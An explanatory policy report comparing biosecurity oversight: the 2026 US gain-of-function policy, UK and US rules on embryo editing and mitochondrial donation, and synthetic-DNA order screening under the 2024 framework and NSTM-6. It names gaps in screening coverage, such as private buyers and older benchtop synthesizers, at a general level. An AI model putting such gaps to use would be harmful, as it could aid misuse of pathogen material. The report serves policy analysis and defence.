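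Drug resistance is a good example of the problem. Regulators expect the developers of a new antiviral drug to find out whether the virus can become resistant to it, because doctors need to know this before they rely on the drug. The research may produce a resistant virus, which is the third outcome on the list. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and reviewers are supposed to weigh such benefits. But the policy does not specify whether a study like this is exempt, needs a review or is allowed because the resistant virus would do little damage outside the laboratory, so two careful universities could reach different conclusions.

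The document is also inconsistent about which institutions need a review committee. One passage requires a committee at institutions whose research has DGOF potential, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life sciences funding. Under the second passage, a small college with one grant to study pond insects would have to find five people qualified to judge dangerous pathogen research.

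In a public statement quoted by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, ASM said that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Segal argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of a ban. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts raised a similar concern about preparedness.

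ASM represents scientists whose grants are at stake, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the 2014 pause gives its argument some support. The pause covered only three types of virus, yet it stopped the MERS work in mice, which NIH then had to exempt. A policy that covers every pathogen will probably catch more projects of this kind. But better training would not stop anyone from deliberately releasing a virus or misusing information. It also would not address the concern that some viruses are too dangerous to make in any laboratory.

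The 2017 framework's definition was also based on properties, but it led to very few reviews, which shows that broad wording alone does not ensure strict enforcement. Under that framework, staff at the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it for review, and they risked little by not referring it. Now the researcher and the university decide first, and both could lose their funding if they miss something. Many will probably declare more projects than they need to or avoid the subject. The review body's annual report will not include research that scientists never propose, so the amount of avoided research will be hard to measure.

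RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt a transparent decision process for dangerous gain-of-function research, with defined, objective criteria that human experts or AI systems could apply. This would keep the risk-based approach while making decisions more consistent. But precise criteria can end up working like a list, and someone could design a project to fall just short of them. Publishing examples of approved and rejected projects might help more, provided the government can describe them without revealing anything dangerous.

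### A ban without a working review system

The prohibition is in place, but the system for reviewing borderline projects does not appear to be. Agencies had until October 18, 2026 to set up the review body and until November 17 to give institutions guidance. The White House and NIH do not seem to have announced either by early December. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes whose latest entry is dated November 16, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. The policy itself causes some of the confusion, because one section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180. The longer period ends on January 16, 2027, when universities must also have their own committees and officials in place.

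The suspension ordered in May 2025 continues until the guidance and the review body both exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that every project flagged as potential DGOF research remains paused. Some of these studies may be safe enough to resume with small changes, but their researchers have no board to ask yet. Some researchers have waited well over a year, longer than the flu researchers' whole moratorium.

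## Licences and bans for editing human embryos

A national board has overseen embryo research in the United Kingdom since 1991, while American virologists are still waiting for one to review their borderline projects. Parliament created the British board, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), in 1990, twelve years after the first birth from in vitro fertilization (IVF). The HFEA licenses both research projects and fertility clinics, so one body oversees the laboratories that might edit an embryo and the clinics that could transfer it to a patient.

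*Activities governed by the Act*, the government's online text of the law, sets out the main prohibitions. Nobody may create an embryo, or keep or use one for research, without a licence. The law also bans keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the appearance of the primitive streak, the line of cells along which the body begins to form. It separately bans placing an embryo with altered DNA in a woman. The HFEA cannot waive either ban, and anyone who breaks one can go to prison for up to ten years. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, the law applies regardless of who funds the work.

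### The first licence to edit embryos

From October 2009, researchers could apply for a licence to edit embryos, according to the HFEA's *Genome editing* (2017), but nobody received one until 2016. The first went to Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London. She wanted to disable genes with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to learn which ones a human embryo needs in its first days. Scientific American reported that she would start with OCT4, a "master regulator" of early development.

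Niakan's project on embryonic stem cells had held a licence since 2005, and she asked to add gene editing when the licence came up for renewal. HFEA inspectors visited in October 2015, and two outside scientists reviewed the plan. One could not support it, doubting that the team would get enough embryos at an early enough stage. The other suggested using a different technique to reduce the genes' activity instead of cutting them.

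A committee of four, including a bishop, considered the application in January 2016. According to the HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016), the members thought that a shortage of embryos might make the research fail but was not a reason to refuse a licence. They accepted that CRISPR would probably give better results than the alternative. The law required them to decide whether the project needed human embryos, and they agreed it did, because mouse embryos develop differently. They found the number of embryos justified, partly because Niakan would start each new step only if the previous one had worked. They also had to find that the research served a purpose named in the Act, such as treating infertility.

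The licence application lacked ethics approval because the local research ethics committee had at first told the laboratory to wait for the HFEA's decision before applying to the committee. The HFEA therefore granted the licence for three years on condition that no editing began until the ethics committee had approved it and HFEA staff had seen evidence of the approval. Niakan could use embryos donated by IVF patients but could not create new ones, and she had to send data to the HFEA every year.

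In 2017 her team reported that embryos without OCT4 usually failed to develop properly. When the researchers later re-examined edited embryos, they found that some cells had lost long stretches of DNA around the cut. This finding was a serious warning for anyone hoping to use CRISPR in a pregnancy, and a complete ban on embryo editing would have prevented the research that produced it.

### Mitochondrial donation

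The UK has made one exception to its ban on implanting altered embryos, to prevent mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors can often test IVF embryos and choose one with few faulty mitochondria, but some women are unlikely to produce any such embryo.

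For these women, embryologists can use pronuclear transfer. They fertilize the woman's egg, take out the nuclear DNA and put it into a donor's egg, which has healthy mitochondria but no longer has its own nucleus. The NHS's Genomics Education Programme estimates that about 99.9% of the child's DNA comes from the mother and father. The technique doesn't edit any genes, but a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

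When Parliament revised the Act in 2008, it allowed ministers to permit techniques of this kind through regulations, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Both houses approved the regulations in 2015, which made the UK the first country to legalize the treatment, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *First results on babies born with pioneering technology* (2025). A clinic needs a special licence to offer it. The only clinic with one is the Newcastle Fertility Centre, which received it in 2017 and must also get the HFEA's approval for each patient.

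By July 1, 2025 the HFEA had approved 35 patients for mitochondrial donation. That month *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reported that 22 women had started or completed the procedure and that eight babies had been born. Newcastle Hospitals' *Eight babies born mitochondrial donation treatment* lists four girls and four boys, including identical twins, born to seven women. The HFEA gives the number of women treated as 25 and Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* gives it as 19. The totals probably differ because they count different stages of treatment.

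All eight babies were healthy at birth, and none showed signs of mitochondrial disease. Three had health problems later, including an abnormal heart rhythm in one child, but their doctors did not think that faulty mitochondria were the cause. A few of the mother's mitochondria can travel with the nucleus. In the babies' blood, the share of mitochondrial DNA with the mother's fault ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level that usually causes illness. That share might rise as the children grow, so the results so far are encouraging but do not show whether the treatment is safe for life.

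The Newcastle team also reported that 8 of 22 women who had mitochondrial donation became pregnant, compared with 16 of 39 who had embryo testing instead, according to Live Science's *8 babies spared from potentially deadly inherited diseases*. The clinic offered the two treatments to women with different degrees of risk, so this was not a fair test of which works better. It suggests, though, that moving the nucleus does not drastically reduce the chance of pregnancy.

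The HFEA publishes its decisions on individual patients, but the public waited much longer for the results. The Guardian reported births from the programme in 2023, two years before the clinic published its papers. In *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*, published in Biopolitical Times, a US group that campaigns against heritable genetic changes criticized the lack of information. With so few families involved, early disclosure might have identified a child, though the clinic could perhaps have released basic totals sooner.

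### The US spending provision

The US has no equivalent of the HFEA. Since December 2015, Congress has instead used the law that funds the FDA to keep the agency from considering trials of heritable genetic changes.

A sponsor must apply to the FDA before testing a new drug or biological product in people, and it can normally begin after 30 days if the agency does not object. If Congress had only refused to fund reviews, an unread application might have taken effect by default. The 2026 provision, in GovInfo's text of the law, therefore bars the FDA from acknowledging applications that involve an embryo with a deliberate heritable change. The law treats such applications as never received, so the trials cannot start.

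NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes editing embryos to make babies as illegal in the US. In practice, a clinic has no lawful way to do it, because it would need the FDA's permission for a trial and a federal spending provision stops the FDA from giving it. That provision does not prohibit private laboratories from editing embryos for research, though some states restrict embryo research. A separate spending provision, first passed in 1996, bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, so NIH has no grants in this field to which it could attach safety conditions.

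The provision also blocks mitochondrial donation. In 2015 a team led by John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, used a related technique for a Jordanian couple and transferred the embryo in Mexico. The mother gave birth to a boy in April 2016. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure in the US, but the provision would have prevented the agency from reviewing a trial if he had proposed one. Oregon Health & Science University lobbied Congress to remove or modify the provision to allow such research, according to The Scientist's *Bill Banning Mitochondrial Replacement Therapy Considered*.

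In 2019, a House subcommittee left the provision out of the next year's bill. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, complained that the provision made the FDA reject every application without considering its merits, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). But she accepted an amendment to restore it. Sanford Bishop, who had originally removed it, came to see it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy acted. Those committees still have not replaced it with a permanent law.

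The House kept the provision in the 2027 spending bill it passed on June 4, 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). The Senate had passed none of its spending bills by late November (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026), and a temporary law funds the government until December 11. Congress may extend that law into 2027, which would give the incoming Democratic majorities a chance to reconsider the provision. In 2019, however, members of both parties wanted to keep it.

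### He Jiankui

In 2018, China had rules against implanting edited embryos, but they did not stop He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. The embryos had no genetic disease to correct. Clinics could already protect a child from the father's infection by washing the sperm before IVF.

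Chinese guidelines issued in 2003 barred this use of edited embryos but carried no criminal penalties. Investigators in Guangdong province later concluded that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules excluded people with HIV from fertility treatment. They also said he had raised the money himself, so he did not have to satisfy a public funder. His consent form presented the project as work on an AIDS vaccine. Several foreign scientists knew about or suspected his plans. Some advised against the experiment, but apparently none alerted the Chinese authorities.

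The project became public on November 25, 2018, when MIT Technology Review reported on documents it had found in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The Associated Press then reported that He Jiankui said twin girls had been born. Three days later he defended the work at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. He Jiankui claimed that the changes would protect the twins, known as Lulu and Nana, from HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). His own data made this doubtful, because he had not reproduced the natural mutation known to give resistance and the edits probably differed from cell to cell.

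In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. Since March 2021 it has been a specific crime in China to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The science ministry's 2024 ethical guidelines also rule out the clinical use of germline editing.

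The forged approval worked because the people who relied on it did not check with the committee that had supposedly issued it. The HFEA would have been harder to deceive in this way, since it issues the licence itself and required Niakan to send it proof of her ethics approval. But a licensing body cannot inspect a project it does not know about, so a UK scientist working secretly with a cooperative clinic might also escape notice until a baby was born.

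### Calls for a ten-year moratorium

On May 27, 2025, three organizations in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade group. The call followed a conference in Washington that March, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). ISCT (2025) gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few cases in which patients would need the technique, and no worldwide agreement on its ethics.

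One safety problem is mosaicism, in which an edit changes some of an embryo's cells but not others. A doctor can test a few cells before implantation, but the rest may differ. Newer tools make some kinds of error less likely but don't eliminate the problem. In June 2026 Chemical & Engineering News reported that base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, had fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others, according to ISCT.

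Whether couples need embryo editing is more disputed. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo, but this doesn't always lead to a baby. Nicole Ezra, whom NPR interviewed, has an inherited condition that often leads to bowel cancer. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband had one embryo without the mutation, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. On average, half of such a couple's embryos would be unaffected, so editing would increase the number they could use. A few other couples, such as those in which both partners have the same recessive disease, would have only affected embryos.

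In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the call for a moratorium and warned of eugenics and greater inequality. Companies that treat existing patients also have a commercial reason to support a pause, because a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in all gene therapy. Their safety concerns may still be valid, and NPR reports that most scientists share them.

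A professional society cannot enforce a moratorium on outsiders. The companies interested in embryo editing rely on private investors rather than public grants, unlike the scientists who paused their work before Asilomar. ISCT responded to news of these companies in *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (November 2025), which asked for enforceable rules.

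### The companies

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three US start-ups that showed interest in editing embryos intended for pregnancy: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Preventive, based in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York.

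Origin Genomics takes stem cells from embryos donated by affected families and tests whether its editing tools can correct the mutations. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials. The company also wants to offer mitochondrial donation if US law changes, and promises oversight by an independent ethics board. Such a board can protect donors by checking how the company obtains their consent, but it lacks the HFEA's power to license laboratories. The Ezras gave the company three embryos and invested in it, a conflict of interest that an outside reviewer should examine closely.

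Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR he believes the companies really want to improve babies rather than prevent disease. Tie denies this and says her only interest is in healthy children. She was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release from prison, but says he has no role in Origin. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Crick Institute, fears that a hasty mistake would set back the whole field and the families it might eventually help.

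### One authority or a funding ban

Neither country appears to have loosened its ban on pregnancies with edited embryos in 2026, but their rules differ in most other respects.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Editing embryos in a laboratory | HFEA licence for each project | No federal licence or federal funding; some states restrict private work |
| Pregnancy with an edited embryo | Criminal offence | FDA cannot consider a trial |
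| Mitochondrial donation | One licensed clinic, with approval for each patient | FDA cannot consider a trial |
| Duration of the ban | Until Parliament changes the law | Congress must keep renewing it |

People who find the UK system too permissive object mainly to the research. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2016) said that Niakan's project was unethical even though the embryos would never become babies. Careful inspection and a 14-day limit do not satisfy someone who thinks it is always wrong to destroy an embryo. Others accept the research but worry that each exception makes the next one easier. Mitochondrial donation gives some support to this worry, since Parliament created the power to allow it in 2008 and used that power seven years later. But Parliament voted on it openly, and ministers cannot use the same power to allow changes to nuclear DNA.

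Some scientists think the UK is too strict. The HFEA itself has proposed extending the 14-day limit to 28 days, so that researchers can study a stage at which many pregnancies fail. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, speakers complained that the law could not keep pace with innovation. They also said that the HFEA had too little power over clinics that sell unproven extras to IVF patients, according to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*. Even a specialist authority can be weak in areas where the law gives it no clear powers.

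In the US, Lowey's objection is hard to answer for mitochondrial donation, because the provision treats a technique with a record of healthy births the same as an attempt to make taller children. Supporters see that breadth as protection. Katie Hasson, who runs the Center for Genetics and Society, which publishes Biopolitical Times, told NPR that some investors openly want mass-produced, genetically engineered people. If the FDA could consider applications, it would mainly judge a treatment's safety and effectiveness, and it has no clear mandate to decide whether parents should be allowed to choose a child's traits.

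The funding ban is also too weak in one respect, because no federal body has to license or count private experiments on embryos. The UK system is better on this point, and it has let doctors treat a small group of patients while collecting evidence about them. It would be hard to copy in the US, where Congress has never agreed on the status of the embryo and can pass a yearly spending ban more easily than a law creating a new regulator.

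Neither system can control what happens abroad. Zhang's patients travelled to Mexico for mitochondrial donation, and R. Alta Charo, a law professor who advises governments and companies, told NPR she fears that clinics in countries with looser rules will likewise offer embryo editing. Parliament would have to amend the Act before a UK clinic could use an embryo with edited nuclear DNA, however strong the medical case. In the US, the FDA could start considering applications as soon as Congress passed a spending law without the provision.

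## Checks on who can buy synthetic DNA

Gene therapists, virologists and embryo researchers all use custom-made DNA. They send a company the sequence they want, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the company builds the molecule from chemicals and ships it. Each letter stands for one nucleotide, and a gene is usually hundreds or thousands of nucleotides long. Customers can buy RNA the same way.

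Most of this DNA is harmless, but the sequences of many dangerous viruses are public because scientists needed them to develop tests and vaccines. In 2002, researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, without a sample of the virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that one of them, Eckard Wimmer, called the work a warning about terrorism. The Canadian team that rebuilt horsepox raised the possibility that smallpox could be made the same way, as a 2024 WIRED podcast transcribed by Podchaser pointed out, so guarding the two official smallpox collections no longer fully controls the virus.

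*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the step from digital sequence to physical material as the main chokepoint for preventing misuse. Before making the DNA, a supplier knows what the customer wants and where to send it, and can decline the order. A check at this step is therefore useful, though not a complete defence. Epstein and colleagues note that buying DNA is only the first step in a complicated process, and that people can obtain pathogens in other ways.

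### From order to shipment

Suppose a vaccine researcher orders a gene from the Ebola virus. The supplier's software compares her order with databases of pathogens and toxins to find what regulators call a sequence of concern. Under US rules issued in 2024, this generally meant a sequence whose closest match was a select agent or, for international orders, an agent under export control. The rules made an exception for sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Without it, the software would flag many genes that anthrax bacteria share with their harmless relatives in the soil.

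Most orders raise no concern and go straight into production. If an order matches a sequence of concern, the supplier passes it to a specialist, who works out what the sequence is and whether the match matters. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is genuine and what they plan to do with the DNA. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes these checks from the point of view of an executive at a DNA supplier. A well-known vaccine laboratory should be easy to verify. A new company may take longer, even if its work is just as legitimate.

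The supplier then makes the DNA, asks for more information or refuses. For some viruses, the complete genome is itself a select agent, so the customer would also need a federal registration and permission for the transfer. If the supplier still has doubts about a customer, it can alert the FBI. Epstein and colleagues say suppliers can find this difficult because customers expect them to keep their designs confidential, and a report may damage that trust.

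The supplier also keeps a record of the order, which could help investigators trace the DNA after an incident. A 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, argues that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know it can be traced.

Human review is the expensive part of screening DNA orders. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR in an interview carried by KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. A computer can clear most orders, but a highly paid employee has to review near matches to a dangerous sequence. As DNA gets cheaper, the cost of that review takes up a larger share of each sale, which gives competitors that skip it a larger advantage.

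### Voluntary screening

The first companies to screen orders were not legally required to. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was among the earliest. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested a program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with the sequences of select agents. The program kept customers' designs confidential by not sending them to an outside database.

Companies also worried about badly written laws. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize smallpox virus without authorization, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence. That definition arguably covered vaccinia, the much milder virus used in the smallpox vaccine. According to Epstein and colleagues, suppliers feared they could unwittingly become involved in a serious felony by filling an order.

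In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was far too small to be dangerous, but the story embarrassed the industry. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common precautions and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

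A federal advisory board recommended in December 2006 that the government set mandatory screening standards and require researchers with federal grants to use suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need to create a regulator. The government introduced the funding requirement 18 years after the board recommended it.

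The companies disagreed about how much checking was enough. In 2009 a group of mainly German firms was finishing a code of conduct that required experts to examine worrying matches. Two of the largest suppliers instead proposed automatically comparing orders with a preselected list, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the proposal within months, after critics objected that many firms already checked orders more thoroughly.

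That November, five companies, including those two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which adopted a protocol for screening both orders and customers. It had 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). To join, a company had to show that it could screen, but nobody was required to test it again. Gammack calls the arrangement largely an honour system. He says screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

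The health department published guidance in 2010 that recommended checking both the sequence and the customer, and following up on any concerns. Its 2023 revision covered more of the market. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that the revision also asked customers to keep records when they passed sequences of concern to someone else, and asked the makers of benchtop synthesizers, which let researchers print DNA themselves, to screen. The guidance was still voluntary. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to Mehta and Hopkins.

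### The 2024 framework

In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tied federal research funding to the guidance. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) would require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed it. Gronvall had argued for such a rule in 2019 because it would turn screening from a cost into a commercial advantage for suppliers.

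Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) lists six duties that the framework placed on suppliers, including screening orders, verifying customers, reporting suspicious orders and keeping records. Suppliers also had to declare that they complied. The framework referred them to technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, where these existed, but let them choose their own screening software.

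*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of the requirements. From April 26, 2025, suppliers were to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides. From October 13, 2026, the length would fall to 50, and suppliers would also look for sequences known to make something toxic or able to cause disease, even from unlisted organisms.

The second stage was technically much harder. A short sequence contains less information, so the software is more likely to flag a harmless one, and a specialist then has to correct the error. Judging what a sequence does is also harder than finding its closest relative. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on October 2 that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised for this stage.

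By then the framework's status was uncertain. It was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump had withdrawn. Nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Executive Order 14292 required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late.

### The policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. Like the 2024 framework, it applies to people and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding, including those that get it through another grantee. They must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified companies, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers".

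The main change is that suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. To qualify, a company must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a NIST-verified screener, verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, compares the policy with its predecessor.

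| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Supplier's own declaration | Certification, with NIST testing of screeners and suppliers |
| Shortest stretch screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Restrictions on who could sell them to grantees | Also a check on each job the machine runs |
| Suspicious orders | Reports from suppliers | Reports from verified screeners as well as suppliers |

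NIST will write the standards for screening and for verifying customers. It will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so differences between suppliers' databases should no longer lead to different answers about the same sequence. NIST already runs monthly exercises for suppliers, and the typical participant was passing them by July 2026, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Suppliers that do not take part may perform worse.

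Benchtop synthesizers are hard for suppliers to screen, because the company that sells the machine does not normally see what its owner makes. Under NSTM-6, a new machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. The policy allows limited offline use, under conditions that NIST must verify.

Verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers must report concerns they cannot resolve, and NIST is to standardize the procedures and deadlines. These rules should make it harder for a supplier to avoid reporting a valuable customer. They could also overwhelm investigators with reports about legitimate vaccine research unless NIST carefully defines what must be reported.

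Customers who break the rules face much the same penalties as under the gain-of-function policy, including loss of federal funding for up to five years and possible consequences for their whole institution. A supplier that fails to comply risks losing its certification and therefore its federally funded business, which may be a sufficient penalty for a company that sells mainly to universities.

The government is phasing in the policy over 340 days, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Until then, much will still depend on what suppliers choose to do.

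### What the policy leaves out

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening is real progress (the article is summarized for Chinese readers in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy and said it would make misuse harder, though he found some of its key wording vague.

Esvelt's larger objection is that the policy does not cover private buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. These rough figures suggest that the policy reaches most of the market but misses a substantial part of it.

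The gap may be smaller in practice, because a supplier with both kinds of customer might find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems. Esvelt hopes suppliers will do this, and NSTM-6 encourages it but has no way to enforce it. NTI points out that a company selling only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Covering three-quarters of customers is less reassuring when the threat might come from one malicious buyer than it would be for a rule on, say, laboratory waste.

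Gronvall is concerned about benchtop synthesizers already in use. The requirements apply to new models, and many laboratories own older ones. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but does not require it. A compulsory recall would have closed the gap sooner, but it would have taken working equipment from laboratories that had bought it legally, and someone would have had to pay to replace it.

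She also notes that the policy applies only in the US and focuses on synthesis, one of several ways to alter DNA. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whatever its origin. Her argument is a good reason not to rely on screening alone, though screening probably costs much less than vaccines or hospital preparedness.

The most immediate problem may be NIST's workload. Before October 2027 it has to write standards, verify screeners, test suppliers and set conditions for machines that work offline. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", which Endy says is uncertain. Esvelt also expects university biosafety officers to have much more work. The gain-of-function policy is already behind schedule, so delays here would not be surprising. If NIST verified only a few screeners by the deadline, researchers might have to wait for ordinary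 DNA, and smaller suppliers could lose customers before they had a fair chance to qualify.

### Bills that would cover every supplier

Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers nationwide. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen, whoever pays for the research. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill would also set up audits and adversarial tests, in which testers try to find weaknesses before a criminal does.

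The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. It appears to be the bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes their bill as narrower than the Senate's. NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate bills. Its preferred version would have the Commerce Department issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences, which may not resemble any known pathogen. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so unfinished bills will have to start again in the next one.

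Supporters of the law include companies that would have to obey it. In June 2026, life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

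Both the DNA and AI industries have an interest in a universal rule. It would stop careless DNA suppliers from undercutting careful ones and, as ChinaTalk observes, put little burden on AI developers, because DNA companies would do most of the work. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones and might shape the rules to keep competitors out. They suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small company could buy a good screener instead of building one.

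Some states have acted without waiting for a national law. A 2022 California law deals with purchases by the state's public universities, and Assembly Bill 1864, introduced in February 2026, proposed wider requirements. Gammack credits California for acting but prefers a national law because suppliers would struggle with different rules in each state.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. These aims can conflict, particularly for independent researchers and new companies, who have no large institution to vouch for them.

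### The UK, the EU and New Zealand

The UK published guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. It is similar to the US health department's 2023 guidance, and both are voluntary. Following the UK guidance is not a condition of funding, but a British supplier that wants federally funded American customers will have to meet the US standard.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would go further than NSTM-6. It would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and a company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to 5% of its annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. Because member states would enforce it, inspections may be stricter in some countries than in others.

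New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory for private companies and leave the details to a regulator. The bill has stalled over its more controversial provisions on genetically modified organisms. Including screening in a larger bill can help get it onto a crowded agenda, but here it has held up a measure that seems to have few opponents.

China had no national screening requirement when Mehta and Hopkins wrote in October 2026, although it has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Some large Chinese companies, including BGI, belong to the IGSC and say they screen. Mehta and Hopkins think the US could influence other countries through trade, since US customers buy roughly 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign companies want to sell to them. They estimate that a domestic US requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about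 half of global orders. NSTM-6 gives the US less leverage than such a requirement would, because foreign companies can still sell to private American buyers without certification.

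## Limits on publishing and sharing dangerous biological information

A DNA supplier can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus, but the customer may well have found the sequence in a public database. An inventory may reveal that a vial has been stolen, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Nobody can trace every copy of a published paper the way WHO could track the declared smallpox stocks.

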